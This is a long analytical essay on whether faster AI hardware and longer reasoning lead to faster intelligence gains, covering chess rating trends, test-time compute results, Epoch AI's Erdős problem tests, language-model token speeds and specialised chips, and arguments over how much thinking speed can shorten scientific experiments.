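Suppose a thermometer reads two degrees too high, and its readings also vary at random by about one degree. Averaging 100 readings reduces the random error to a tenth of a degree, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to a hundredth, but the average is still two degrees too high. A faster thermometer and a faster averaging program would produce a more precise average sooner, without correcting the two-degree error.

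With other methods, each step brings the answer closer to the correct value. One such method finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly averaging a guess with 2 divided by that guess. Starting from 1, it gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.414216, which is correct to five decimal places. If the answer is due in a millisecond, a machine that can complete three rounds in that time gives a more accurate answer than one that can complete only two.

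A faster machine can take more steps before a deadline, but the extra steps improve its answer only if its method can use them. Even then, the improvement stops once the answer is the best possible, as in Hutter's example of tic-tac-toe.

Walsh's dog has a fixed set of methods. A person with time to spare might put the faulty thermometer in melting ice, see that it reads two degrees, and subtract two from every reading afterwards. The extra time helps because the person uses it to correct the method. The dog is therefore a fair comparison for a machine that can only repeat what it already does, but a poor one for a machine that can find and correct faults in its methods.

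Walsh's answer to this, which he considered one of his strongest arguments, was that doing a task is different from getting better at learning tasks. Baidu's program Deep Speech 2 learned to transcribe Mandarin better than people do, but it did not get any faster at learning. People made all the improvements to the learning algorithms, by thinking long and hard. This was a fair description of AI when he wrote it, but it has become less accurate. Ord lists cases in which AI found better ways to train neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices (the main calculation in such networks) and ran experiments to improve AI systems. He calls these examples minor, and people still chose the problems, but they are improvements in method.

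A machine that can improve its methods may still run out of improvements. Like Chalmers, Walsh considered gains that halve with each generation, so that the total levels off. Yampolskiy replied that shrinking gains can also add up without limit, as in the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … Both are right about their own series, but speed matters very differently in the two. In Walsh's, a faster machine only reaches the same limit sooner. In Yampolskiy's, the total takes 12,367 terms to pass 10. At one term a month, that would take about a thousand years, but a machine a thousand times as fast would take about one year.

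Some evidence shows how quickly improvements get harder to find. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad cites an economic review of the research behind Moore's Law, which found that the progress produced by a given amount of research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. He argues that replacing the fishermen with machines will not change this, because it is a fact about the pond.

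The research needed for each doubling rose by a factor of 18 over 43 years, or about 21 doublings, so each doubling took some 14% more research than the one before. That would stretch the four-year series to about four years and eight months, so this rate of decline alone would not prevent a speed explosion. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks, an application of Amdahl's law, is a stronger objection, because the parts of an algorithm that cannot get faster limit the speed of the whole.

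### Problems that outgrow the computer

Walsh also argued that some problems grow too quickly for any increase in speed to keep up. Suppose a shop must decide whether to stock each of 50 products, and the only way to find the best selection is to try every one. Each product doubles the number of selections, so there are 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. A computer that checks a billion selections a second needs 13 days, and one a million times as fast needs about a second. With 70 products, the faster computer needs about two weeks. Because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, a computer a million times as fast can handle only about 20 more products in the same time.

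How much a faster computer helps depends on how the work grows with the size of the problem. The table shows what happens when a computer that can barely manage a problem of size 100 is made a million times faster.

| Work needed for a problem of size N | Largest problem before | Largest problem after |
|---|---|---|
| N (checking each item once) | 100 | 100 million |
| N² (comparing every item with every other) | 100 | 100,000 |
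| N³ (comparing items in threes) | 100 | 10,000 |
| 2ᴺ (trying every combination) | 100 | about 120 |

The writer Ramez Naam applied this to the design of minds, in posts that *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes. He argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, a machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only about 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, or 70% as intelligent as the machine itself. He concluded that intelligence would not grow explosively. Gwern answers that the machine could get to 100% just by copying itself, so the calculation can't be right as it stands. But a copy is not an improvement, and the mistake doesn't refute Naam's underlying worry that each further step up is harder than the last.

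Gwern accepts that the work required rises as problems grow, but argues that this limits machines much less than Naam supposed. Computational complexity theory, which studies how that work grows, mostly deals with exact answers in the worst case, while in practice an approximate answer is often enough. A well-known hard problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list once and returns to the start. By 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one, and had solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly. People can also change the problem, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor for a robot that finds its way badly.

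Naam's example was protein folding, whose exact physics is far too complex for any computer to simulate. AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind, later learned to predict the shapes of many proteins from known examples, without simulating the physics. This is a good counterexample to Naam's argument, and it also supports Walsh, because the progress came from a better method as well as faster computers.

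Gwern also replies that machines facing the same growth in difficulty can differ in speed by several orders of magnitude, and that a machine can acquire more hardware. These two replies work well for the middle rows of the table but hardly at all for the last, where a million times as much computing adds only about 20 to the size of the largest problem a machine can solve.

Small advantages can also have large consequences. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human chess player in history, reached a peak rating of about 2882, and in 2016 the chess program Komodo was rated 3358. The rating formula predicts that Komodo would score 94% against him. If that is its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. This reasoning suits contests, where a slightly better player can take the whole prize. It is less convincing for work such as designing a drug, where a slightly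 better candidate may be only slightly more useful.

Some problems have no general method for solving them, and Walsh rightly says that no amount of speed will provide one. Yampolskiy replies that a machine doesn't have to solve those problems to be superintelligent, since people can't solve them either.

### What chess ratings measure

Chess offers a long record of what faster computers achieved at one task. Players are rated on a scale that the physicist Arpad Elo devised, and only the difference between two ratings matters. A player rated 100 above an opponent should score 64% of the points in their games, counting a draw as half a point each. The expected share rises to 76% with a lead of 200 and 91% with a lead of 400.

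In January 2018, writing for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out that the rating of the best chess programs had risen in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, by about 50 points a year. Over the same period, computing power doubled about every 18 months and the programs' algorithms also improved exponentially. Exponential growth in these inputs had produced only linear growth in playing strength.

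On these figures, the programs gained about 75 points for each doubling of computing power. Part of that gain came from better programs. If half of it did, doubling the speed alone added fewer than 40 points, which raises a player's expected score against an equal opponent from 50% to about 55%.

The gains are so modest because of how chess programs search. With about 30 legal moves in a position, looking one move further ahead means examining about 30 times as many positions. A program that checked every line would therefore see only about four moves further on a computer a million times as fast. Real programs gain more than that because they skip most lines, but each extra move still multiplies the work.

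Felten suspected that designing machines might resemble chess. In his model, a machine's rate of self-improvement depends on the logarithm of its intelligence, so a machine 1,000 times as intelligent as some starting level improves only three times as fast as one 10 times as intelligent as that level. Intelligence would then grow barely faster than linearly, and Good's explosion would not happen. He admitted nobody could be sure, but thought people who predict an explosion had to explain why machine design would be different from chess.

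Some readers objected that a straight line on Elo's scale might really be exponential progress. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agreed that the scale could be changed. He defined an alternative rating, ExpElo, that makes the same predictions from the ratio of two ratings instead of their difference. On that scale, the same history of chess programs is an exponential curve. He still considered Elo's scale the natural one, because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI and the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide.

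Ord made the objection again in 2026, with more theory. Elo ratings come from a model in which each player has a strength, and the odds of one player beating another are the ratio of their strengths. A rating is the logarithm of strength, so if a program gains 50 points a year, its odds against a fixed opponent grow by a third every year and double about every two years and five months. Ord concludes that it is unclear whether chess programs have improved linearly or exponentially. Walsh had made the same point about measures of intelligence in 2016, but called it a quibble.

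Ord is right that the shape of the curve depends on the scale, so Felten's straight line is weak evidence about explosions. But even when measured by the odds, the scale that favours the programs, strength grew much less than computing power. Over thirty years, an increase of a third a year multiplies the odds by about 5,600, while twenty doublings multiply computing power by about a million.

The same difficulty affects measures of AI in general. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates models by the length of task they can complete, measured in the time a skilled person would need. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that if ability were proportional to that length, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it. On another index of AI capability, progress over the same years looks steady and linear.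 Felten himself, in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, called putting numbers on intelligence "fraught with complexity".

Chess at least has a ceiling on both Elo's scale and Felten's alternative. Suppose a player makes a mistake on 1% of moves, a game lasts 50 moves, and no game has more than one mistake. Half of the player's games then have no mistakes. If the player draws those games against a perfect opponent and loses the rest, they score 25% of the points, which puts them 191 rating points below perfection. The table continues Felten's calculation for players who make fewer mistakes.

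| Moves that are mistakes | Games with no mistake | Score against a perfect player | Rating points below perfection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 25% | 191 |
| 0.5% | 75% | 37.5% | 89 |
| 0.25% | 87.5% | 43.75% | 44 |

Halving a program's mistakes gains it about 100 rating points the first time, but only 45 the next. Felten cited an estimate that perfect play would rate about 3600, when the best programs rated 3400 to 3500. He expected progress to level off within a few years. A faster computer can still reduce the mistakes of a program near perfect play, but this raises its rating only a little.

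One of those programs, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, also bears on Walsh's doubt that a higher clock rate could replace years of experience. As one of Felten's readers noted, AlphaZero taught itself in a few hours to play chess better than any person. It gained its experience by playing against itself at computer speed. Speed can shorten the years of training a person needs when a machine can generate its own experience this way, but not when experience comes only from waiting to see what happens.

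### Language models that think for longer

A language model performs a fixed number of successive operations for each token it produces, much as a brain has time for only about a hundred steps in half a second. The model must write more tokens to perform more steps, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so it can write down an intermediate result and build on it. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used model trained to reason at length in this way before answering. Researchers call the computation a trained model uses to answer a question test-time compute, and they have since studied what increasing it achieves.

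In *DOoM*, Kuleshov, Kompanets and colleagues (2025) gave 26 models mathematics and physics problems in Russian, from school exercises to olympiad questions. Models that wrote more tokens usually scored higher, with a correlation of 0.71. Tokens per second correlated less strongly with score, at about 0.5. Token count therefore statistically accounts for about half of the variance in score, and speed for about a quarter.

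This doesn't show that writing more made the models better, because those that write the most are often newer and trained specifically to reason. Some results suggest that writing more does little by itself. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model and the closest in these results to Walsh's dog, wrote nearly twice as much as the larger Gemma 3 27B but scored less than half as well (0.18 compared with 0.40). Alibaba's QwQ 32B wrote over 2 million tokens and scored 0.53, while OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote 1.4 million and scored 0.71.

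A fairer test gives the same model more chances. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and counts a problem as solved if any run got it right. The total rose with more runs but levelled off, and Epoch AI ruled out that another 100 runs would solve many more problems. When it added runs by other models, the combined total still seemed likely to stay below 70%. That limit applied to the models of the time, which did not include GPT-6 Astra.

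Such a plateau is unsurprising given the arithmetic of repeated attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem, 32 independent attempts give it a 97% chance of solving it at least once. If its chance is one in ten thousand, 32 attempts give it 0.3%, and another 100 raise this only to 1.3%. Repeated attempts therefore soon solve the problems the model has a reasonable chance at, and barely help with the rest. They also require some way to recognise a correct answer. A person who gets 32 different answers to a question and can't check any of them is little better off than with one.

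Longer reasoning can make an answer worse. If each step has a 1% chance of containing an error that the model never notices, a chain of 50 steps is free of errors about 60% of the time, and a chain of 500 steps less than 1% of the time. To avoid this, a model that reasons for longer has to catch its mistakes or take fewer unnecessary steps.

### Sixty-eight open problems

In September 2026 Epoch AI tested what AI models could achieve on unsolved mathematical problems with a fixed budget for thinking. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, catalogues them. Bloom chose 68 that he thought both important and difficult, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Each model had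 one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the four other models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) solved none. All five had the same budget, so the choice of model mattered more than the money here, though two successes are too few to measure by how much.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets, and it eventually solved five. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list every success:

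| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. In the set 1, 2, 4, 8, every selection of numbers has a different sum. Erdős asked whether the largest number in any such set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, where n is the number of members. Astra showed that it need not be. It had already found this disproof in the official run, but doing so cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it towards the score.

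All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, about eleven times the roughly $20,000 spent on the official run, and produced two and a half times as many solutions. This is a rough measure of the returns, because Epoch AI varied the set-up and spent some of the money on problems Astra had already solved. Most of the extra attempts solved nothing. Astra made 172 complete attempts on 56 of the other problems, two to five on each, without solving any of them. In that respect the results resemble GPT-5's plateau on FrontierMath.

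A faster Astra would not have scored higher. Its successful attempts cost about $15 an hour, so $300 paid for roughly 20 hours of work, and its failed attempts ran out of money long before the 72 hours were up. With chips ten times as fast at the same price per token, it would have found the same two proofs in about an hour and a half each and failed on the same problems sooner. A lower price per token could have raised the score, since some of the later solutions cost more than $300.

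The need for a formal proof also makes the test harder than the mathematics alone. Earlier in 2026 an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, about points exactly one unit apart, in an 18-page argument. The formal proof, in Lean, took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a known result that nobody had yet put into Lean. A model may therefore find the idea but run out of money before finishing the formal proof.

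By 29 October, people or machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from more than 700 proofs that OpenAI had released that month. So some of the problems that Astra had failed to solve on every attempt were solved within two months, though we can't tell from the count alone whether a better model or a larger budget made the difference.

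## 2024 to 2026: how fast language models think

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. It turns the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, often about a hundred. Each layer multiplies the numbers by large tables of weights, the values the model learned in training. The model uses the last layer's output to calculate a probability for every token it could write next. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

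Much of this has to happen in order. A layer cannot start on a token until the layer below has finished with it, and the model cannot write a token until it has the previous one, which is part of its input. But a single layer may involve billions of multiplications that don't depend on one another, so a chip can do huge numbers of them at once.

This makes reading much easier to speed up than writing. If a user pastes in a long report, the model has all of the report's tokens from the start and can process them together in each layer. It can also write answers for many users at the same time. That raises its throughput but not its serial speed, so no single answer arrives sooner.

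### From a billion ticks to fifty tokens

In January 2024, Ege Erdil calculated how long a language model takes per token in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. His example was NVIDIA's A100, a GPU whose clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second. Each access to the nearest memory on the chip takes about 30 ticks, and each access to the next nearest takes 200 to 350. Starting each new piece of work adds more delay. As a result, the A100 needs about 4.5 microseconds to multiply even two tiny tables of numbers. Multiplying tables large enough to keep most of the chip busy takes at least 100 microseconds.

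Erdil assumed a model with 100 layers and two such multiplications per layer, all in sequence:

100 microseconds × 200 = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second.

Each token therefore takes about 28 million clock cycles, four times as long as the 5 milliseconds between pulses of a rapidly firing neuron.

The limit of 50 comes from the need to use the chip efficiently, not from physics. At 4.5 microseconds each, the 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows about 1,100 tokens a second. No single chip could run a large model that way, because the tables would be far too big. A company could split each multiplication among many chips, but most of their capacity would go unused, and the chips would lose time exchanging results.

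Erdil preferred to compare brains and machines by total operations per second. He put the brain at about 10¹⁵, roughly the same as one H100, the A100's successor, and concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of the time thought faster than people. That conclusion goes too far, because operations per second measure throughput, and someone waiting for an answer cares about serial speed. In the discussion under his post, Erdil himself estimated that a model wrote about 20 words a second, compared with one for a quick typist. But he was right that a chip's clock rate is a very poor guide to how long a token takes.

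### A multiplier for every weight

An engineer who works on chips for running AI models replied that Erdil was correct about GPUs, but that other hardware could be far faster. Every connection in a brain is a separate physical object, and all of them can work at once. A GPU has a limited number of multipliers and uses them for one group of weights after another. By the engineer's count, an H100 has 563,818 multipliers, so a machine with a separate multiplier for each weight of a 175-billion-weight model would need about 310,000 times as many. That machine could finish a layer in a few clock ticks, and the engineer thought it might run a million times as fast as a brain.

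Erdil objected that a single chip with enough multipliers for a whole brain would cover about two square kilometres. Light would take so long to cross it that its clock could tick only about 300,000 times a second. The engineer answered that nobody would build it as one chip. Thousands of smaller chips could each handle part of a layer, and optical links could carry the results to the next layer.

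To support the figure of a million, the engineer estimated that when a person reacts to something in 300 milliseconds, the signal passes through at most 187 layers of neurons. A machine that spends ten ticks on each layer would need a clock rate of about 6.25 gigahertz to do the same in a millionth of the time. At the 1.755 gigahertz of an H100, the machine would be about 280,000 times as fast as the person.

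The main obstacle to building it is cost. A token passing through 100 layers uses the circuits of one layer at a time, and the other 99 sit idle unless they are processing other users' tokens. The engineer expected companies to keep using slower, shared hardware because it earns more money. The engineer also saw no use for such speed in early 2024, because models running at their ordinary pace went badly wrong or got stuck in a loop within minutes.

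Another reader argued that whenever AI has managed a task, it has done it far faster than people. Erdil countered that in 1997, a chess program on an ordinary computer could match the best human players only if it had vastly more time than they did. He also thought the size of AI's speed advantage varied greatly between tasks. Computers multiply whole numbers at least ten billion times as fast as people, but by his estimate they write text only about 20 times as fast. A model with fewer layers would write even faster, but the text would be worse.

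Gwern, who is more interested in how fast a human-level machine could eventually be, points out in *LLMs can be faster* that no law of nature limits thought to human speed. Gwern recommends demonstrations on fast chips as a way to imagine a mind that is very quick but not very clever. The engineer's design supports the claim that a machine could think faster than people do, but whether anyone will pay for one depends on how much a faster answer is worth.

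### Speeds on sale in late 2026

Nearly three years after Erdil's post, some of the most capable models still wrote at about the speed he had calculated. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced 45 to 49 tokens a second in November 2026, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a profile by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 produced 62, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*. OpenAI and Anthropic had both released newer versions by then. OpenAI does not disclose Astra's size, so outsiders cannot tell how much it has used better chips to run a larger model instead of a faster one.

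Much faster models were also on sale, but they were weaker. In October the two fastest in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* were Celeris-1, at 1,521 tokens a second, and K2 Horizon 375B, at 1,109. In November K2 Horizon scored 18 on the company's intelligence index, while the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*. The same trade-off appears within one developer's range. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude 4.5 Haiku* lists the small Haiku model at 109 tokens a second with a score of 17, and the larger Fable at 65 tokens a second with a score of 53.

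Some models work on many tokens at once instead of writing strictly one after another. Inception's Mercury 2 is a diffusion model, which starts with a rough version of a whole passage and revises it over several rounds. Inception claimed a speed of 1,009 tokens a second, but independent measurements reported by AI := Driven (2026), a website that follows AI releases, put it at about 655. Even the lower figure is over ten times Astra's speed. The gap between the two figures is a good reason to wait for measurements before relying on a maker's claim.

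Customers can also pay to have the same model write faster. In February 2026 Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that ran at 2.5 times the normal speed for six times the price (Willison 2026, *Claude*). The premium has since fallen. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $40 per million output tokens, or $80 in a fast mode that is up to 2.5 times as quick. Anthropic's *Fast mode* states that the model and its abilities stay the same, and that the mode mostly speeds up the writing rather than shortening the wait before it starts. OpenAI also sells a faster service at a premium, described in its *API Fast mode*, so a model's standard speed is partly a commercial choice.

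### Why a faster token costs more

A chip has to fetch a model's weights from memory before it can multiply by them, and for a large model the fetching takes longer than the multiplying. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*. NVIDIA's B300 chip can read 8 trillion bytes a second, so if each weight takes up one byte, it needs about 6 milliseconds to fetch the weights for one token. Even if the multiplications took no time, the chip could write at most about 160 tokens a second for one user. In practice, a company spreads the model over many chips, which fetch their shares of the weights at the same time but then have to exchange results. DeepSeek V4 Pro writes 78 tokens a second.

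Once a chip has loaded the weights, it can use them for several users' tokens in the same step, which engineers call batching. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured the effect of batching on a B300. They ran Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model with 1.7 billion weights, and gave each user a long prompt of about 15,000 tokens.

| Users sharing the chip | Wait between one user's tokens | Tokens a second for all users | Energy per token |
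|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.15 milliseconds | 445 | 0.99 joules |
| 4 | 2.95 milliseconds | 1,284 | 0.46 joules |
| 16 | 6.35 milliseconds | 2,346 | 0.35 joules |

When the chip serves sixteen users instead of one, it produces five times as many tokens, but each user waits three times as long for the next token. The operator can therefore charge less per token by serving more users at once. Faster service means fewer users per chip and fewer tokens to sell, which probably explains much of the price of a fast mode, though Anthropic mentions only a "faster inference configuration".

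A smaller model is faster, but by less than its size suggests. Manohararajah and Thangarasa compared seven models on the same chip and found that one with a sixteenth as many weights as another wrote only about three times as fast. Every token seemed to carry a fixed delay of about 1.1 milliseconds, however small the model. That delay would limit even a model with no weights to about 900 tokens a second. The researchers attribute it mainly to the general-purpose software and circuitry that guide a GPU through a long chain of small operations, but they inferred this from the pattern of delays rather than tracing the cause directly.

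Speculative decoding is a common way to get several tokens from a single pass through a large model. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, since it can process existing text in parallel. It keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own choice. If four guesses in a row are right, the large model advances five tokens in little more than the time of one. The gain depends on the text, because a small model can easily guess the end of a stock phrase but will often be wrong at the step of an argument where the large model's ability matters most.

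### Chips built for one model

Manohararajah and Thangarasa work for Exstill, which has designed a chip to remove the fixed delay and the trips to memory. Its circuits follow the structure of one type of model, and all the weights and conversations stay on the chip. They estimate it would write 19,921 tokens a second for each of twelve users, 110 times as fast as a B300 with the same load.

Nobody has made this chip. The estimate comes from detailed simulations of its circuits, and its authors accept that better-tuned software on the GPU would cut the advantage by about half. The estimate also applies only to a model with 1.7 billion weights, about a thousandth as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has. The company's second design, for a model with 4 billion weights, would generate 13,998 tokens a second for each of four users. Exstill intends both designs for minor jobs that support a large model,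 such as screening messages for safety or guessing tokens in advance.

Another company, Taalas, has a working chip with the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B built into it. Taalas reports 17,000 tokens a second for one user, enough to write a 100,000-word novel in about eight seconds. But a new model needs a new chip, which Taalas expects to take about two months. The chip also stores each weight in 3 or 6 bits, which lowers its quality somewhat. Manohararajah and Thangarasa tested the service and estimated that it predicts text about as well as an uncompressed model with 1.7 billion weights. They had to infer this from its answers, and they have a competing design.

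They also collected figures for NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 chips that keep a model's weights in fast memory next to the circuits that do the arithmetic. The table compares these systems with DeepSeek's ordinary service.

| System | Weights in the model | Tokens a second for one user | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exstill design | 1.7 billion | 19,921 | Simulation of an unbuilt chip |
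| Taalas HC1 | 8 billion | 17,000 | Maker's figure |
| Groq 3 LPX with Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 3,400 | Outside measurement |
| Groq 3 LPX with a very large model | 2 trillion | about 400 | Maker's projection |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion, 49 billion used per token | 78 | Speed of the service on sale |

The systems handled different loads, so the exact ratios between their speeds mean little. The speeds in the thousands all belong to small or medium-sized models. If NVIDIA's projection is right, special hardware could run a very large model at eight or nine times Astra's speed. That would matter a great deal to someone waiting for an answer, but it is far smaller than the millionfold speedups in Bostrom's examples.

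### Words, bits and thoughts

Astra's 45 tokens a second come to about 2,000 words a minute, at three quarters of a word per token. The human rates below are typical of adults working in English.

| Human activity | Words a minute | Astra's writing speed in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | 40 | 50 times as fast |
| Speaking | 150 | 14 times as fast |
| Reading silently | 240 | 8 times as fast |

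Fifty tokens a second is about nine times ordinary human reading speed, though Erdil described it as not far from that speed. His comparison of writing with typing was more accurate.

Measuring speed in bits gives a similar answer. Zheng and Meister estimate that people process about 10 bits a second. The number of bits in a piece of text depends on how hard it is to predict. Claude Shannon estimated about one bit per letter for ordinary English. Modern models predict text better than that, and Llama 3.1 8B needed 0.55 bits per character on the texts that Manohararajah and Thangarasa used. At those rates, with about four and a half characters to a token, Astra writes roughly 110 to 200 bits a second. That is 11 to 20 times the human figure, whereas a chip's clock rate is ten million times a neuron's firing rate.

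This still doesn't compare thinking speeds, because a token is not a thought. A person can have an idea without putting it into words. An experienced chess player may need only a cognitive cycle or two to see that a king is in danger, and then a minute to explain why. A language model reasons at length by writing, so its text includes much that a person would leave unspoken, but many of its tokens only finish a word or a set phrase. At three cognitive cycles a second, a person completes one cycle in the time Astra takes to write 15 tokens, but nobody has shown how much thinking 15 tokens contain.

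Models also differ in how much they accomplish per token. K2 Horizon writes more than twenty times as fast as Astra, yet it took longer in Artificial Analysis's tests, averaging 3.9 minutes per task to 3.1 for Astra at its lowest setting. Astra at that setting also scored higher, 43 to 18. If K2 Horizon kept up the speed measured in October, it wrote about 260,000 tokens per task, and Astra only about 9,000.

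### Time to finish a whole task

For most purposes, the useful measure is how long a job takes from start to finish. Users can choose how much effort Astra puts into an answer, and Artificial Analysis tested each setting on the same index.

| Effort setting | Tokens a second | Wait before the answer begins | Minutes per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 49 | 3 seconds | 3.1 | 43 |
| Medium | 46 | 6 seconds | 6.6 | 52 |
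| High | 48 | 37 seconds | 8.0 | 55 |
| Extra high | 47 | 97 seconds | 9.4 | 55 |
| Maximum | 45 | 200 seconds | 19.2 | 57 |

The model writes at nearly the same speed across settings, but its time per task rises sixfold because it writes more. Claude Fable 5.2, the highest scorer in November, took even longer, at 41.5 minutes per task. A model that takes longer may be doing more thinking, as the people who solved the hardest puzzles in Schirner and colleagues' data seem to have done.

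A better model can also finish a task sooner by taking fewer wrong steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on OSWorld 2.0, a test in which a model operates a computer's programs as a person would. Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks at about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol completed 65.7% at about 75 minutes. These are OpenAI's own figures, and it simulated the delays instead of timing the service in use. Tokens per second would not measure this saving, since it can come from needing fewer steps.

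None of these results includes the time a person would need for the same tasks. OpenAI claims that Astra can do many time-consuming chores faster than its users can. That is plausible for chores such as filling in a long series of forms, but a fair test would have to time people and models on identical work and count the time people spend checking and correcting the result. Comparing speeds also requires a task that both can complete, which rules out the Erdős problem from 1931, because people had not settled it before Astra did.

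### Fifty workflows and one engineer

Companies can finish a large job sooner, without making any single model faster, by running many copies at once. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how AI models translated the code of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. They ported 535,496 lines in 11 days, in about 50 parallel workflows under one engineer.

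That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, but each workflow averaged fewer than a thousand, or about one line every minute and a half. A model that writes 50 tokens a second can produce a ten-token line in a fifth of a second, so a single copy writing without a break could have typed the whole program in about 30 hours. Fifty workflows took 11 days because typing is a small part of porting software, which also requires reading the old code, running the new version and fixing what doesn't work.

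If one workflow had done everything at the same average pace, the job would have taken 550 days. Nearly all of the speedup came from running many workflows in parallel, so the project is closer to Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence than to his speed form. Porting suits this approach unusually well because different workflows can translate different files, and the old program shows what the new one should do. Designing Bun originally would have been much harder to divide, because each decision about how it should work depended on earlier ones.

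The project still had only one engineer in charge, who would have needed thirteen and a half hours to read a single day's output at one line a second.

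## 2008 to 2026: whether faster thinking brings the future closer

Jarred Sumner's fifty workflows ported Bun in 11 days partly because a computer can test new code within minutes. Many inventions that people hope to get from fast machines take much longer to test. Bostrom's "telescoping of the future" includes a cure for ageing, and testing a drug for that means waiting to see whether the people who take it live longer.

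In late 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, turned this difficulty into an argument against the singularity in *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium. "Thinkism" is his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He imagined that people recognise a smarter-than-human AI on 12 February 2045, the 97th birthday of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and wrote that "not much" would happen the next day.

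Believers in the singularity expected faster progress. In a scenario that Kelly quotes, the AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, learns to design proteins in a few more, and emails orders for them to laboratories. Two days later a courier delivers the proteins, which assemble themselves into a tiny device for building better devices. Even in this scenario, a mind a thousand times faster would save only a few hours, because the delivery would still take two days.

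Kelly thought the real waits would be far longer. Nobody knows enough about how cells age to work out a cure from the published literature, so researchers have to experiment on living things, which takes days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A computer can run a simulated cell very fast, but researchers must still check the simulation against real cells, which don't speed up. Kelly accepted that AI would speed up science and hoped it would do so significantly.

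Kelly's objection is strong against a forecast of cures within days, but much weaker against one of cures within ten years. The ten-year forecast depends on how much of research is spent waiting, and Kelly says only that thinking may be a small part of science.

### Fewer, smaller and better-chosen experiments

*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply on another blog, argues that people often have the facts they need long before they use them. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. Craftsmen were making lenses 2,700 years ago, but nobody built a microscope until modern times. In such cases, more thinking could have brought an invention forward by centuries without new experiments.

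The reply also argues that a better mind needs less evidence. People can recognise most faces in pictures of only 12 by 14 pixels because they have already seen thousands of faces in full detail. The example shows that old evidence can replace new evidence, but this is little help in understanding a process in the cell that nobody has observed.

The more practical half of the reply lists ways to get results sooner. Researchers could run experiments faster, use less material, run many at once and choose better ones. One laboratory robot tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. This increases the number of tests done in a given time, but it doesn't speed up tests that must be done in sequence. If cells need a week to respond, two tests still take at least two weeks when the second depends on the results of the first.

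Choosing better experiments could save far more time. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. If each experiment takes a month and depends on the one before, the work would take ten months instead of 83 years. The ratio is a guess, and most of the gain would come from thinking better, but speed could help because a fast researcher would have years of its own time to plan each experiment, like Hutter's investor with her daily market report.

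Prediction programs can also replace some experiments. AlphaFold 2 does this for protein folding, one of the problems in the scenario Kelly mocked. But it learned from protein shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so the time it saves later researchers depends on that earlier work.

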